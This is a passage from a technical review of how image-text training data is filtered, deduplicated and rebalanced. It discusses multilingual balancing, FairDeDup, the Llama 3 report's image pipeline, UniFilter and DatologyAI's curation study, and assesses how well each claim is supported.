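One reply to these findings is that the conflict comes from too little data, and a large enough collection would serve everyone. Wang and colleagues tested this with datasets of 1, 10 and 100 billion unfiltered pairs, training each model on 100 billion samples in total. For their largest model, which had a ViT-H/14 encoder, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.4 to 75.1 percent and changed COCO scores little. Accuracy in naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 40.9 to 46.3 percent. The share of images for which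 the model found the right Telugu caption rose from 26.9 to 34.7 percent.

Adding more data had less effect on disparities between groups. The paper reports that these disparities shrank overall, and the gap between the best and worst regions on GeoDE narrowed by 0.3 to 1.2 points across the three model sizes. But the gap between income groups on Dollar Street stayed near 30 points, falling by about a point for the smallest and largest models and growing by 0.6 points for the middle one. The preference for the label "Male" didn't decrease consistently either.

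Changing the mix of languages improved results for rare languages more than adding data did. Seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Māori, together made up 0.8 percent of the collection. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1 percent of the training samples. The table shows results for the ViT-L/16 model, with retrieval scores averaged over languages.

| Training data | Retrieval, seven rare languages | Retrieval, other languages | ImageNet |
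|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pairs | 22.9% | 53.3% | 70.3% |
| 10 billion, rebalanced | 28.0% | 52.5% | 69.5% |
| 100 billion pairs | 25.0% | 54.6% | 71.5% |
| 100 billion, rebalanced | 29.9% | 54.3% | 71.2% |

Rebalancing the smaller collection raised the score for the seven languages by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 for collecting ten times as many pairs. Scores elsewhere fell by less than a point. But scores stayed very low for Māori, the rarest language. It accounts for 0.001 percent of the collection, or about a million of its 100 billion pairs, so the model was trained on each one about 1,000 times. The model's success rate in finding the right image for a Māori caption rose from 0.4 to just 3.8 percent. For Swahili, which has about 46 times as many pairs, it rose from 10.4 to 21.8 percent.

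### Balancing concepts within each language

Chuang and colleagues removed MetaCLIP's English-only rule and balanced the concepts in each language separately. A program identifies each caption's language and matches the caption against a list of entries in that language. As in MetaCLIP, it then thins out entries whose number of matches exceeds a threshold, but the threshold now depends on the language. In English, entries below the threshold account for about 6 percent of all matches, and the program sets the threshold for every other language to give the same share.

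For example, a small language might have five entries, with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 14,000 and 80,000 matches. The three rarest together have 6 percent of the matches, so the threshold is 3,000. The program samples each match for the fourth entry with a probability of 3,000 / 14,000, or 21 percent, and each match for the fifth with a probability of about 4 percent. MetaCLIP's English threshold of 170,000 would keep every match for all five entries, and the most common entry would make up most of the data.

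The researchers added these changes one at a time, using ViT-B/32 models and the same number of samples. The last column shows the average zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with the category names translated into 280 languages.

| Captions and lists | ImageNet | Translated ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English captions, English list | 67.5% | – |
| All captions, English list | 66.9% | – |
| All captions, one merged list | 62.1% | 31.2% |
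| A list for each language, English threshold | 61.1% | 31.5% |
| A list and threshold for each language | 64.7% | 31.5% |

Separate thresholds recovered 3.6 points of accuracy in English but barely changed the results in other languages. This is probably because lower thresholds remove many non-English pairs, so English gets a larger share of a fixed training run. English accuracy was still 2.8 points below the English-only model's.

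The main results come from models with the much larger ViT-H/14 encoder:

| Training data | Samples seen | ImageNet | 37 DataComp tasks | Translated ImageNet | Dollar Street | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 68.7% | – | 37.2% | 52.8% |
| All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 67.2% | 47.1% | 37.2% | 65.8% |
| All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% | 37.9% | 69.0% |

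With the same amount of training, using all languages instead of only English raised landmark accuracy by 13 points, left Dollar Street accuracy unchanged and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points. This trade-off was smaller than in *No Filter*. It disappeared when Chuang and colleagues trained on 2.3 times as many samples, so that the model saw as many English pairs as the English-only model had.

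The researchers conclude that English and non-English data can benefit each other. But they didn't train an English-only model on 29 billion samples, which might also have passed 80.4 percent on ImageNet. The experiment shows that a large model can learn other languages without losing accuracy in English if it gets extra training, but not that non-English pairs are the better use of that computation for someone who cares only about English tests. With the smaller ViT-L/14 encoder, the largest that OpenAI used for CLIP, the same extra training still left ImageNet accuracy 0.7 points lower and the average over DataComp's tasks 2.5 points lower than English-only training did.

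### Deduplication and the people in the pictures

SemDeDup ignores captions, but it can still change which people appear in the data. At a loose threshold, it may treat photographs of different doctors in white coats as duplicates and keep only the one least typical of its cluster, regardless of who is pictured.

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, changed that last step. They wrote descriptions of 110 groups, such as "old Indian woman", and used CLIP to turn each description into an embedding. Within each cluster, their method works as follows:

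1. Pick an image at random that the program has not yet processed, and find all its duplicates.
2. Find the description that the images kept so far resemble least, on average.
3. From the group of duplicates, keep the image that is most similar to this description, and delete the others.
4. Repeat until no images remain.

If the doctors kept so far have an average similarity of 0.24 with "old white man" and 0.19 with "young Black woman", the program keeps whichever duplicate best matches "young Black woman". (For the first group in a cluster, it keeps the image with the highest average similarity to all the descriptions.)

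The researchers trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/16 encoder on the 375 million pairs they could still download from LAION-400M, and on halves of that set chosen by SemDeDup and FairDeDup. They tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs labelled with 52 occupations and similar categories. A gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between how often a model recognises an occupation in one group of people and how often it recognises the same occupation in another.

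| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 66.4% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| Gender, average gap | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone, average gap | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average gap | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average gap | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

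SemDeDup widened both gender gaps, slightly narrowed the age gaps and had mixed effects on the skin-tone gaps. FairDeDup improved on SemDeDup in every fairness comparison except the one with younger people. ImageNet accuracy with FairDeDup was 0.4 points lower than with SemDeDup and 1 point lower than with the full data.

A search test with another set of faces gave similar results for gender. For queries such as "a photo of a smart person", the over-represented gender exceeded its fair share of the top 1,000 results by about 13 percent with all the data, 17 percent with SemDeDup and 13 percent with FairDeDup. For age, FairDeDup worsened the over-representation.

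Many of these differences are small, and Slyman and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Every model trained for 16 epochs, so models given half the data got half as much training. No model was trained on a random half of the data for comparison, so it's unclear whether SemDeDup widened the gender gaps through its choice of images or through shorter training. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup doesn't have this problem because their datasets were the same size.

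Direct evidence shows that SemDeDup changes which people remain in a dataset. Slyman and colleagues applied SemDeDup and FairDeDup to FACET's images, using ten different clusterings. The share of people whom annotators had not labelled as masculine fell from 32.9 percent to 31.9 percent with SemDeDup and 32.3 percent with FairDeDup. The difference between the methods was consistent but small, and FACET has far fewer images than a web dataset.

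FairDeDup can choose only among images in the same cluster. If male and female dancers end up in separate clusters, each group of duplicates contains dancers of only one gender, so FairDeDup cannot balance them.

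## What the Llama 3 report discloses about its image data

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report describes how the company prepared image data for its own models, whereas most of the experiments covered so far were designed to compare ways of choosing data. Meta filtered image-text pairs for quality, removed duplicates, resampled the rest to balance the concepts, and added text extracted from the images to the captions. The report explains most of these procedures but omits nearly all the settings, and Meta published no experiment that removes or changes a step.

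### What Meta trained on the data

The vision models connect an image encoder to a Llama 3 language model through an adapter made of cross-attention layers. While training the adapter, Meta continued to train the encoder but left the language model unchanged so that its performance on text-only tasks would stay the same.

| Training stage | Data | Image size |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 2.5 billion pairs, five epochs | 224 × 224 pixels |
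| Adapter, initial training | About 6 billion pairs | Up to four tiles of 336 × 336 pixels |
| Adapter, annealing | About 500 million images | Larger tiles, size not given |

Annealing here means a final stage of training on a smaller, selected dataset. That dataset contains about 350 million resampled image-text pairs and about 150 million examples from five other sources.

It is unclear whether the encoder's original training data went through this pipeline. Meta writes that it trained both the encoder and the adapter on the resulting dataset. But it also cites MetaCLIP for its pre-trained encoder, and the description closely matches a MetaCLIP model Xu and colleagues had already trained. Both are ViT-H/14 models trained on 2.5 billion pairs. The Llama 3 encoder's five epochs amount to 12.5 billion samples, compared with 12.8 billion for the MetaCLIP model.

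Unlike the Llama 3 pipeline, MetaCLIP's did not filter by CLIP score, and it balanced concepts with a different formula. To find duplicate images, Xu and colleagues reduced each image's embedding to 64 numbers and kept only the sign of each, which gives a 64-bit hash. If Meta reused the MetaCLIP encoder for Llama 3, the Llama 3 pipeline affected only the adapter's training and the further training of the encoder alongside it.

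### Quality filtering

Meta removed pairs with non-English captions and pairs below a certain CLIP score. The report's wording suggests that Meta also used other rules to detect poor captions, but the report doesn't name any.

Meta doesn't disclose its CLIP-score threshold or which CLIP model it used to compute the scores. The report also omits the number of image-text pairs before filtering, so readers can't tell whether Meta's filter was as strict as those that worked best in DataComp.

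The English rule probably removed many pictures from places where people write in other languages, as in the experiments described above. The rule is also consistent with Meta's model card *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, for a version released in September 2024, which lists English as the only supported language for tasks that combine images and text.

Meta claims no specific benefit for this stage. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), one of the papers Meta cites for resampling, suggests that some models tolerate noisy labels well. The researchers trained image classifiers to predict the hashtags on a billion Instagram pictures. Replacing 10 percent of the hashtags with random ones lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier built on the trained network by less than 1 percent, and replacing 25 percent lowered it by around 2 percent. This is weak evidence about mismatched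 captions in CLIP training, where filtering clearly helped. The adapter's training differs from both, and Meta did not publish a test of it.

### Deduplication

Meta found duplicates with an internal version of SSCD, the copy-detection model described earlier, using embeddings of 512 numbers. It sped up the search with k-means clusters, grouped the matches into connected components and kept one image-text pair from each component.

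The report omits the similarity threshold, the share of images removed and the rule for choosing which pair to keep. It also doesn't mention any safeguard against chains of matches that join unrelated images.

Other papers that used SSCD give more detail. *DINOv2* (2023), a Meta paper on training image encoders without captions, describes a nearly identical procedure. The researchers retrieved 64 neighbours for each image, linked those with a similarity above 0.6, and kept one image from each connected component. This reduced 1.3 billion images to 1.1 billion, or by about 15 percent. Aubin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.75 and found that pairs above it were consistently crops, flips, recoloured versions and other copies, while pairs below it included different frames from the same series, which they wanted to keep. *HiDream-O1-Image* reports removing about 20 percent of images but,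 like the Llama 3 report, doesn't give the threshold.

These projects started with different collections, so their results can't be used to estimate how much Meta removed. The threshold matters particularly for a model that must read charts and documents, because SSCD can misidentify charts with different data as copies. Meta may have deleted such charts as duplicates, unless its internal version of SSCD is better at telling them apart.

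*DINOv2* also removed images that were too similar to the training or test images of its benchmarks, using a lower threshold of 0.45, which left 744 million images. The Llama 3 report does not mention such a step for its image data. The Instagram researchers kept copies of benchmark images in their training data but measured the possible effect. They found duplicates of 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and counting all 150 as errors would have lowered their model's accuracy from 84.2 to 83.9 percent.

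### The evidence Meta cites for deduplication

Meta says it removes duplicates to reduce computation on redundant data and to reduce memorisation. It supports both reasons with citations instead of its own results.

SemDeDup is the most relevant citation on reducing computation, but its largest reductions came from removing many images that were only similar. Meta used a copy detector, so a better comparison is probably SemDeDup's strictest setting, which removed a fifth of the data without lowering ImageNet accuracy.

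Meta also cites *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, in which Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) studied models trained only on text. They found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in a widely used dataset. Models trained on the deduplicated data needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy and produced memorised text about a tenth as often. These results support both of Meta's reasons for deduplicating when the data is text, but an image-text model processes its data differently.

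The remaining citation for computation is *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), a paper on an image generator. Its test of deduplication measured memorisation, not computation or accuracy. The researchers compared two models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an earlier generator. They trained one on data with only exact duplicates removed, and the other on data with near-duplicates (SSCD similarity above 0.5) removed as well.

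They then generated 500 pictures from each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training examples. A model generating new pictures should produce a different one each time, so they looked for nearly identical outputs. If at least ten pictures from the same caption matched one another, they counted them as probably memorised. To avoid matching pictures only because both had a grey background, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared the tiles that differed most. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of potentially memorised examples by a factor of five.

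This is good evidence that SSCD can reduce memorisation in image generators. Meta also cites Carlini and colleagues and Somepalli and colleagues, who studied the same problem. But the Llama 3 vision models produce text, so they can't reproduce a training photograph. They might repeat a private caption or a memorised document, but Meta doesn't report testing its vision models for this.

### The square-root resampling rule

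What the Llama 3 report calls resampling is a form of balancing. Meta first built a vocabulary of n-grams, which are single words or short sequences of words, from text sources that it considered high-quality. It then counted how often each one occurs in the dataset. If a caption contains an n-gram with fewer than $T$ occurrences, the pair stays. (Meta writes "in the vocabulary", but presumably means in the dataset, since a vocabulary lists each n-gram once.)

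For other captions, a program draws each n-gram with probability $\sqrt{T/f_i}$, where $f_i$ is its number of occurrences. It keeps the pair if it draws at least one. A pair's chance of staying is therefore

$$P=1-\prod_i\left(1-\min\left(1,\sqrt{T/f_i}\right)\right)$$

MetaCLIP works the same way but uses $T/f_i$ without the square root. The next table compares the two rules at MetaCLIP's threshold of 20,000, since Meta doesn't disclose $T$ for Llama 3. The last two columns show how many times the program would draw each n-gram on average.

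| Occurrences of the n-gram | Probability, MetaCLIP | Probability, square root | Draws, MetaCLIP | Draws, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100% | 100% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 713,000 ("Tokyo") | 2.8% | 16.7% | 20,000 | 119,000 |
| 2 million | 1% | 10% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 54 million ("photo") | 0.04% | 1.9% | 20,000 | 1.04 million |

MetaCLIP's rule gives every common entry the same number of draws, while the square-root rule only reduces the differences between entries. "Photo" occurs 76 times as often as "Tokyo" in the raw data and gets about nine times as many draws. At the same threshold, the square-root rule keeps far more pairs. A pair with the caption "photo of a street in Tokyo" would have a 33 percent chance of being kept, compared with 4.9 percent under MetaCLIP's rule.

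Both rules favour captions with many n-grams. Suppose every n-gram in a caption occurs $100T$ times. Under the square-root rule, a caption with one such n-gram has a 10 percent chance of being kept, and a caption with five has a chance of $1-0.9^5$, or 41 percent. Under MetaCLIP's rule, the chances are 1 and 4.9 percent, so the longer caption's relative advantage is slightly greater.

Longer captions often describe a picture more fully, but a shop's list of search keywords also contains many n-grams. The CLIP-score filter should remove some of these keyword lists.

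### Where the rule comes from

The formula first appeared in research on text. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), researchers trained a model to learn a vector for each word from the words around it. Very common words such as "the" taught the model little, so they discarded each occurrence of a word $w$ with probability

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{t}{f(w)}}$$

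Here $f(w)$ is the word's share of the text. With $t$ at $10^{-5}$, a value they used, a word that makes up 1 percent of the text keeps about 3 percent of its occurrences. They chose the formula heuristically because it cuts common words sharply while keeping their order by frequency. It sped up training and improved the vectors of rare words.

Meta uses the formula to discard whole image-text pairs instead of single words, so each rejection removes an image and its entire caption. A pair kept because of a rare n-gram also keeps the common words in its caption. Common words therefore remain more frequent in Meta's dataset than the formula alone implies.

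The Instagram researchers tested square-root sampling on images. Their most common hashtag, #fineart, occurred more than a million times as often as the rarest, #shirtfront. They trained three networks, using the natural mix, square-root sampling and uniform sampling, which aims to give each hashtag equal weight. They then used each network's output to train a simple classifier on ImageNet. Each form of resampling raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percent on tests with 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000 classes.

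This is a controlled test of balancing, but it differs from Meta's rule in several ways. The researchers repeated images with rare hashtags instead of discarding images with common ones. Under the square-root version, an image got

$$r=\max_i\,\max\left(1,\sqrt{t/f_i}\right)$$

copies, where $f_i$ is the frequency of its hashtag $i$. A hashtag at a hundredth of the threshold led to ten copies, compared with 100 under uniform sampling. Because an image's rarest hashtag alone set the number, having many hashtags gave it no further advantage. The networks also learned to predict hashtags, so two copies in the same batch did not become false negatives as they would in CLIP.

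Uniform and square-root sampling gave similar gains, so the experiment supports balancing but not the square root in particular. The cluster-sampling experiments of Liang and colleagues, published after Llama 3, offer a closer comparison. They didn't test a square root, which is $\alpha=0.5$ in their formula, but 0.4 and 0.6 both gave better ImageNet accuracy than the original proportions and worse accuracy than 0.2, the best setting. A square root may therefore capture much of the benefit without being the best choice. However, Liang and colleagues balanced clusters of images, whereas Meta balances words.

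### Text extracted from images

Meta also ran its own text-recognition program on the images and added the extracted text to the captions. If a photograph of a wine bottle had the caption "a gift for Dad" and the label read "Vintage Port 1985", the new caption would contain both, so the model would learn to read the label as well as describe the scene.

This seems a sensible way to train a text-producing model on images that a CLIP-based pipeline might reject, but it could harm contrastive training. Lin and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on captions repeating the text in an image had much lower ImageNet accuracy. This is another reason it matters whether Meta's encoder came from MetaCLIP or learned from the new captions from the start.

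Meta writes that the extra text "greatly improves" tasks such as document understanding, but it doesn't compare scores with and without that text. Meta also converted pages of documents into images and paired them with their text, so good results on documents could come from either source. They could also come from the encoder's continued training, which Meta says improved text recognition too, again without giving figures.

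According to the report, Meta also scanned the images for child sexual abuse material, removed other sexual or violent content, and blurred faces. Meta believes that removing unsafe material makes the model safer without making it less helpful, but the company reports no measurements of either effect.

### Why the annealing stage can't show the effect of better data

For the annealing set, Meta used n-gram resampling to reduce its image-text pairs to about 350 million. If these came from the main set of 6 billion, about one pair in 17 remained. Meta argues that resampling favours richer descriptions and so selects better data.

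The mathematics supports the first part of this argument, because selecting fewer pairs requires a lower $T$, which strengthens the preference for long captions. If $T$ falls to a sixteenth of its value in the example above, a caption with one n-gram has a 2.5 percent chance of being kept and a caption with five has an 11.9 percent chance. The longer caption is then 4.8 times as likely to be kept, up from 4.1 times. MetaCLIP's human ratings also suggest that balanced selection finds better captions. But Meta published no ratings of its annealing data and no comparison with a random 350 million pairs.

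The five other sources add further kinds of training:

- images with boxes or masks around the objects named in the text
- screenshots of web pages, from which the model predicts the code for a marked element
- questions about images with their answers
- images with captions written by an early version of the model
- computer-made charts, tables, flowcharts and equations, each with a text version

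At the same time, Meta raised the image resolution to help with tasks such as reading infographics. It also restarted the learning rate at $2\times10^{-5}$, a fiftieth of the initial rate in the main run, and gradually lowered it. Any improvement during annealing could come from the resampled captions, the new sources, the higher resolution, the learning rate or more training.

Later work at Meta shows that resolution alone can matter. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (*Perception Encoder*, 2025) kept the data and training compute fixed while changing other parts of CLIP training. Adding a final stage with 336-pixel images, instead of stopping at 224 pixels, raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average over six versions of the test, including sketches and objects in unusual positions, by 1.4 points. Their model was not generative, and infographics would probably benefit more from higher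 resolution than ImageNet photographs do.

Annealing also took a large share of the released models' computation. For the model with 11 billion parameters, Meta reports 147,000 GPU-hours of initial training and 98,000 of annealing. For the 90-billion-parameter model, each stage took 885,000. If the dataset sizes in the Llama 3 report also apply to these models, and each stage made one pass over its data, annealing used eight times as much computation per image as initial training for the smaller model and twelve times as much for the larger one. Higher resolution or repeated passes over the data could account for some of this difference.

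To isolate the effect of resampling, Meta would need to anneal two copies of the same model with identical settings, one on the resampled pairs and one on a random sample of the same size. A third run could add the five other sources.

### Meta's claims and the support for them

The report makes several claims about the benefits of its data processing, with different kinds of support:

| Claimed benefit | Support in the report |
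|---|---|
| Deduplication saves computation | Citations: one paper on CLIP, one on text-only models and one on an image generator |
| Deduplication reduces memorisation | Citations to work on memorisation |
| Resampling helps with rare categories and fine distinctions | A statement without figures; the citations are for the method |
| Resampling for annealing selects better pairs | The argument that it favours richer captions |
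| Adding extracted text greatly improves reading tasks | An observation without figures |
| Generated captions are more comprehensive than the originals | An observation without figures |

Meta may well have run internal experiments behind some of these statements. The claim about resampling is also plausible because MetaCLIP's balanced data greatly improved recognition of bird species and aircraft models. But that data also worsened recognition of cars and handwritten digits, and Meta doesn't mention any losses.

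The published results for the finished models don't test the claim about rare categories either. Meta evaluated image understanding on six benchmarks, which cover college-level problems, ordinary photographs, scientific diagrams, charts, text in photographs, and documents. None specifically measures recognition of rare objects or similar species. Meta reports that its largest model beat OpenAI's GPT-4V on all six and was slightly behind Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models differ in far more than their image data, so the comparison can't show what the pipeline contributed.

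Training after annealing can also change the scores a lot. Meta reports that the 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.3 on DocVQA, the document benchmark, before instruction tuning and 88.4 after it. The two scores come from different parts of the benchmark, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of tuning. Even so, a good final score on documents is weak evidence for any one step in preparing the web data.

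### Later publications from Meta

The Llama 3.2 model card gives the size of the pretraining data as 6 billion image-text pairs and the cutoff date as December 2023. Meta's announcement of the models, *Llama 3.2* (2024), describes training first on "large-scale noisy" pairs and then on a medium-sized, higher-quality set. Neither document gives the missing CLIP-score threshold, SSCD threshold or value of $T$, and neither compares models trained with and without one of the data steps.

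*Perception Encoder* reports many controlled experiments on images, but they test the training method, not data selection. They all use the same 2.3 billion pairs, which Bolya and colleagues selected with MetaCLIP's text-based method. Larger batches, a different optimiser, higher resolution and several other changes together added about 2 points on ImageNet and almost 6 on the average over the six versions. Some of the data-selection methods described above produced similar gains. Comparing two companies' encoders therefore reveals little about their data unless the training methods match.

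The researchers trained their final models on 5.4 billion pairs, again selected with MetaCLIP's method, but did not train a comparison model on pairs selected another way.

They did test captions for videos, which is relevant to Meta's claim about generated captions. They took an encoder trained only on images and trained it further on 17 million videos, varying the text. With only the original titles and descriptions, the encoder found the right COCO image for a caption 47.3 percent of the time, down from 49.4 percent before this training. When the text also drew on captions written by a model, the score was 56.0 percent. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, at 83.2 and 83.5 percent. The captioning model had been trained on captions corrected by people, so the gain depends partly on their work.

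## Whether the gains carry over to models that generate text

Most of the controlled experiments described so far trained CLIP models and tested them on classifying images or matching them with captions. The same data could affect generative models differently, because they are trained and tested in other ways.

If developers leave a generative model's image encoder unchanged, training on better data can improve how the language model uses the encoder's output, but it can't restore visual detail that the encoder discards.

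The loss also works differently. For an image $I$ with a text of $T$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_T$, the model learns to predict each token from the image and the tokens before it:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid I,w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})$$

The captioning loss for an image doesn't involve any other image's caption, so two copies of an image in one batch do not create false negatives the way they do in CLIP. Mismatched captions still do harm. If a photograph of a shoe has the caption "Free delivery on all orders", the model learns to write about deliveries when shown a shoe. The wording of captions probably matters more than it does for CLIP, because a generative model learns to imitate that wording, while CLIP only has to tell one caption from another.

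Developers test generative models on tasks such as reading documents, counting objects and solving problems from diagrams. The CLIP models in DataComp scored close to random guessing on counting, so their scores can't show which data would help a model learn to count.

### The same filters in both kinds of model

*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* introduces UniFilter, a filter based on a vision-language model, and tests it with both CLIP and a generative model. The filter was trained on captions that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote for 40,000 web images at four levels of quality. The worst captions were unrelated to the image, the next had serious errors, the next had a single mistake, and the best were accurate and detailed.

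They compared UniFilter with DFN, the CLIP-based filter described earlier, on the 99.6 million pairs they could still download from DataComp's medium pool. For the generative test, they kept each filter's top 30 percent of pairs and trained on 5 billion tokens, less than one full pass. The model combined an unchanged SigLIP encoder with Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows the model's average score on five sets of questions about images.

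| Filter | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, retrieval | CLIP, 38 tasks | Generative model, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | 34.4 | 25.9 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| UniFilter | 29.8 | 27.9 | 34.3 | 31.3 |

DFN was 4.6 points ahead on ImageNet but 2.6 points behind in the generative test, so the better ImageNet score did not indicate better data for the generative model. The filters ranked in the same order on retrieval as in the generative test, perhaps because well-written captions help with both. With only two filters, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

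The best share of data to keep also differed. Fang and colleagues had found that DFN worked best for CLIP when it kept 15 percent of the pool, the setting used in the CLIP column above. In the generative model, keeping 30 percent instead of 15 raised the average score from 27.7 to 28.4 with DFN and from 28.3 to 31.3 with UniFilter. (The paper gives 29.3 for UniFilter at 15 percent, but the five scores average 28.3.) Repetition probably explains little of the gain, since 5 billion tokens would mean fewer than two passes over the smaller set. The researchers think stricter filtering left too little variety.

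The comparison also included MLM-Filter, an earlier filter that can score a pair on four criteria. Selecting pairs by how well the text fits the image gave an average of 30.2, and selecting them by the quality of the writing gave 30.4. The writing criterion gave the best result on questions about text in photographs, 35.2 compared with 32.5 for UniFilter and 30.7 for DFN.

The experiment didn't include a model trained on unfiltered captions. It therefore shows which filters chose better pairs, but not how much filtering helped.

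The test of filters on web documents, in which images and paragraphs alternate, did include an unfiltered baseline. Every model trained on the same UniFilter captions and on 5 billion tokens of documents. The DFN version only removed images that didn't match any paragraph, while UniFilter kept the best 15 percent of documents. The table shows average scores on the same question sets, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

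| Filter for documents | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 43.9 | 47.4 |
| DFN | 25.2 | 45.5 | 47.4 |
| UniFilter | 28.4 | 46.2 | 50.2 |

Filtering with UniFilter improved every average, and the gains were largest when the prompt contained no examples. But scores also depended heavily on the prompt's format. Changing only the template of the examples moved the accuracy of the model trained on unfiltered data between 35.0 and 42.2 percent on one question set. UniFilter's documents were also about twice as long as the unfiltered ones and had an average of 3.2 images instead of 2.0. Longer documents with more images look more like a prompt with several examples, so their length may explain part of the gain.

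UniFilter's advantage over DFN remained after the researchers trained the models on 575,000 instructions and answers. The average score was 38.1 with UniFilter documents, 35.0 with DFN documents and 30.7 for a model without the earlier training. On MMMU, a test of college-level problems, the scores were 42.0, 39.8 and 40.5 in the same order, so the earlier training on DFN documents did not help on that test.

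### DatologyAI's comparison

In May 2026, the company DatologyAI published a larger comparison, *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026). It started with MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection of 12 million instructions and answers about images, and used the roughly 10 million samples that have a single image. One set of models trained on this data as it was, apart from the removal of test material. The other set trained on a version that DatologyAI had changed in four ways:

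- deduplication, using both images and text
- filtering, to remove malformed or uninformative samples
- mixture design, which adjusts how much of each kind of data the model sees
- synthetic data, some of it general and some written for particular tasks

Everything else was the same. Each model combined a SigLIP2 encoder with a Qwen3 language model and was trained on 25 billion tokens. DatologyAI trained each combination of dataset and model size three times and did no further tuning.

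At about 2 billion parameters, the changes raised the average over 20 public benchmarks by 11.7 points. DatologyAI used the task formats of eleven of these benchmarks to shape the new data. The average over the other nine, which it did not use for this purpose, rose by 7.2 points. The table also splits the results by type of task, using the paper's individual scores.

| Benchmarks | Original data | Curated data | Gain |
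|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 53.8 | 65.5 | 11.7 |
| 11 that shaped the data | 55.1 | 70.5 | 15.4 |
| 9 that did not | 52.2 | 59.4 | 7.2 |
| 4 grounding tests | 31.2 | 65.1 | 33.9 |
| 16 other tests | 59.5 | 65.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 spatial tests, among the 9 | 45.3 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| The 6 others among the 9 | 55.6 | 57.9 | 2.3 |

Grounding means locating the object that a phrase describes, usually by giving the coordinates of a box around it. Only four of the benchmarks test grounding, but they account for 58 percent of the overall gain. Three tests of spatial relations account for about four fifths of the gain on the nine unused benchmarks. Other gains were smaller, at 4.6 points on DocVQA's document questions and 3.8 points each on counting and mathematics. Scores on the two captioning tests rose by less than a point.

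The low baseline on grounding seems partly due to imprecise boxes. On three grounding test sets, the baseline placed the centre of its box inside the right region 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent after curation. A stricter measure counts a prediction as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes is at least seven-tenths of the total area they cover. On this measure, the score rose from 14.6 to 70.0 percent. Synthetic grounding examples could explain this jump by giving the model practice at writing exact coordinates, but no run left out the synthetic data to test this.

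The paper also reports that curation makes training more reliable. On *DatBench* (2026), a test suite from an overlapping group of researchers, the standard deviation between repeated runs fell from 2.47 to 0.82 points, averaged over nine abilities. Again, grounding accounts for most of the change. Without grounding, the average fell only from 1.01 to 0.73, and the variation increased for three of the other eight abilities.

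DatologyAI repeated the 2B comparison with longer sequences of training data, keeping the total number of tokens the same:

| Sequence length | Gain on all 20 | Gain on the 16 without grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| 8,192 tokens | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| 16,384 tokens | 11.9 | 3.1 |

The overall gain looks stable only because the baseline became much worse at grounding, where its score on one test dropped from 44.3 to 13.3 percent. On the other tasks, the gain roughly halved. It shrank less as model size increased, from 8.3 points for the 1B model to 6.2 for the 2B and 6.0 for the 4B.

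### What the 11.7 points can and can't be credited to

The comparison is good evidence that changing the data alone can greatly improve a generative model. The evidence is stronger because the runs were repeated and samples that matched the tests were removed from both datasets. Scores also rose on all nine abilities in *DatBench*, which leaves out questions that models can answer without the image. The average gain was 11.3 points, or 5.6 excluding grounding.

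But DatologyAI changed all four parts of its pipeline together, and its appendices include no run that adds or removes a single part. The result therefore doesn't show how much deduplication or filtering contributed on its own. A large part of the gain could come from the synthetic data, which adds new examples instead of selecting among existing ones.

The starting data are also very different from raw web pairs. MAmmoTH-VL combines existing training datasets, and language models had rewritten many of the answers. Its duplicates come from overlap between those datasets rather than from thousands of websites copying the same logo, and filtering it doesn't involve choosing between good and bad alt-text.

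DatologyAI sells data curation, so it benefits commercially from reporting large gains. The paper describes each part of the pipeline in a short paragraph without giving thresholds, proportions or the amount of synthetic data, so it is hard for others to reproduce the pipeline or test its parts separately.

The paper's comparison with other companies' models should also be read with caution. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B scored 67.3 on the 20 benchmarks, 1.8 points above DatologyAI's 2B model, but used an estimated 87 times as much computation in training. The estimate multiplies each model's size by its number of vision-language training tokens, so it leaves out any computation DatologyAI used to filter its data and write new examples. Qwen3-VL-2B also scored much higher on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, at 84.4 compared with 70.6.

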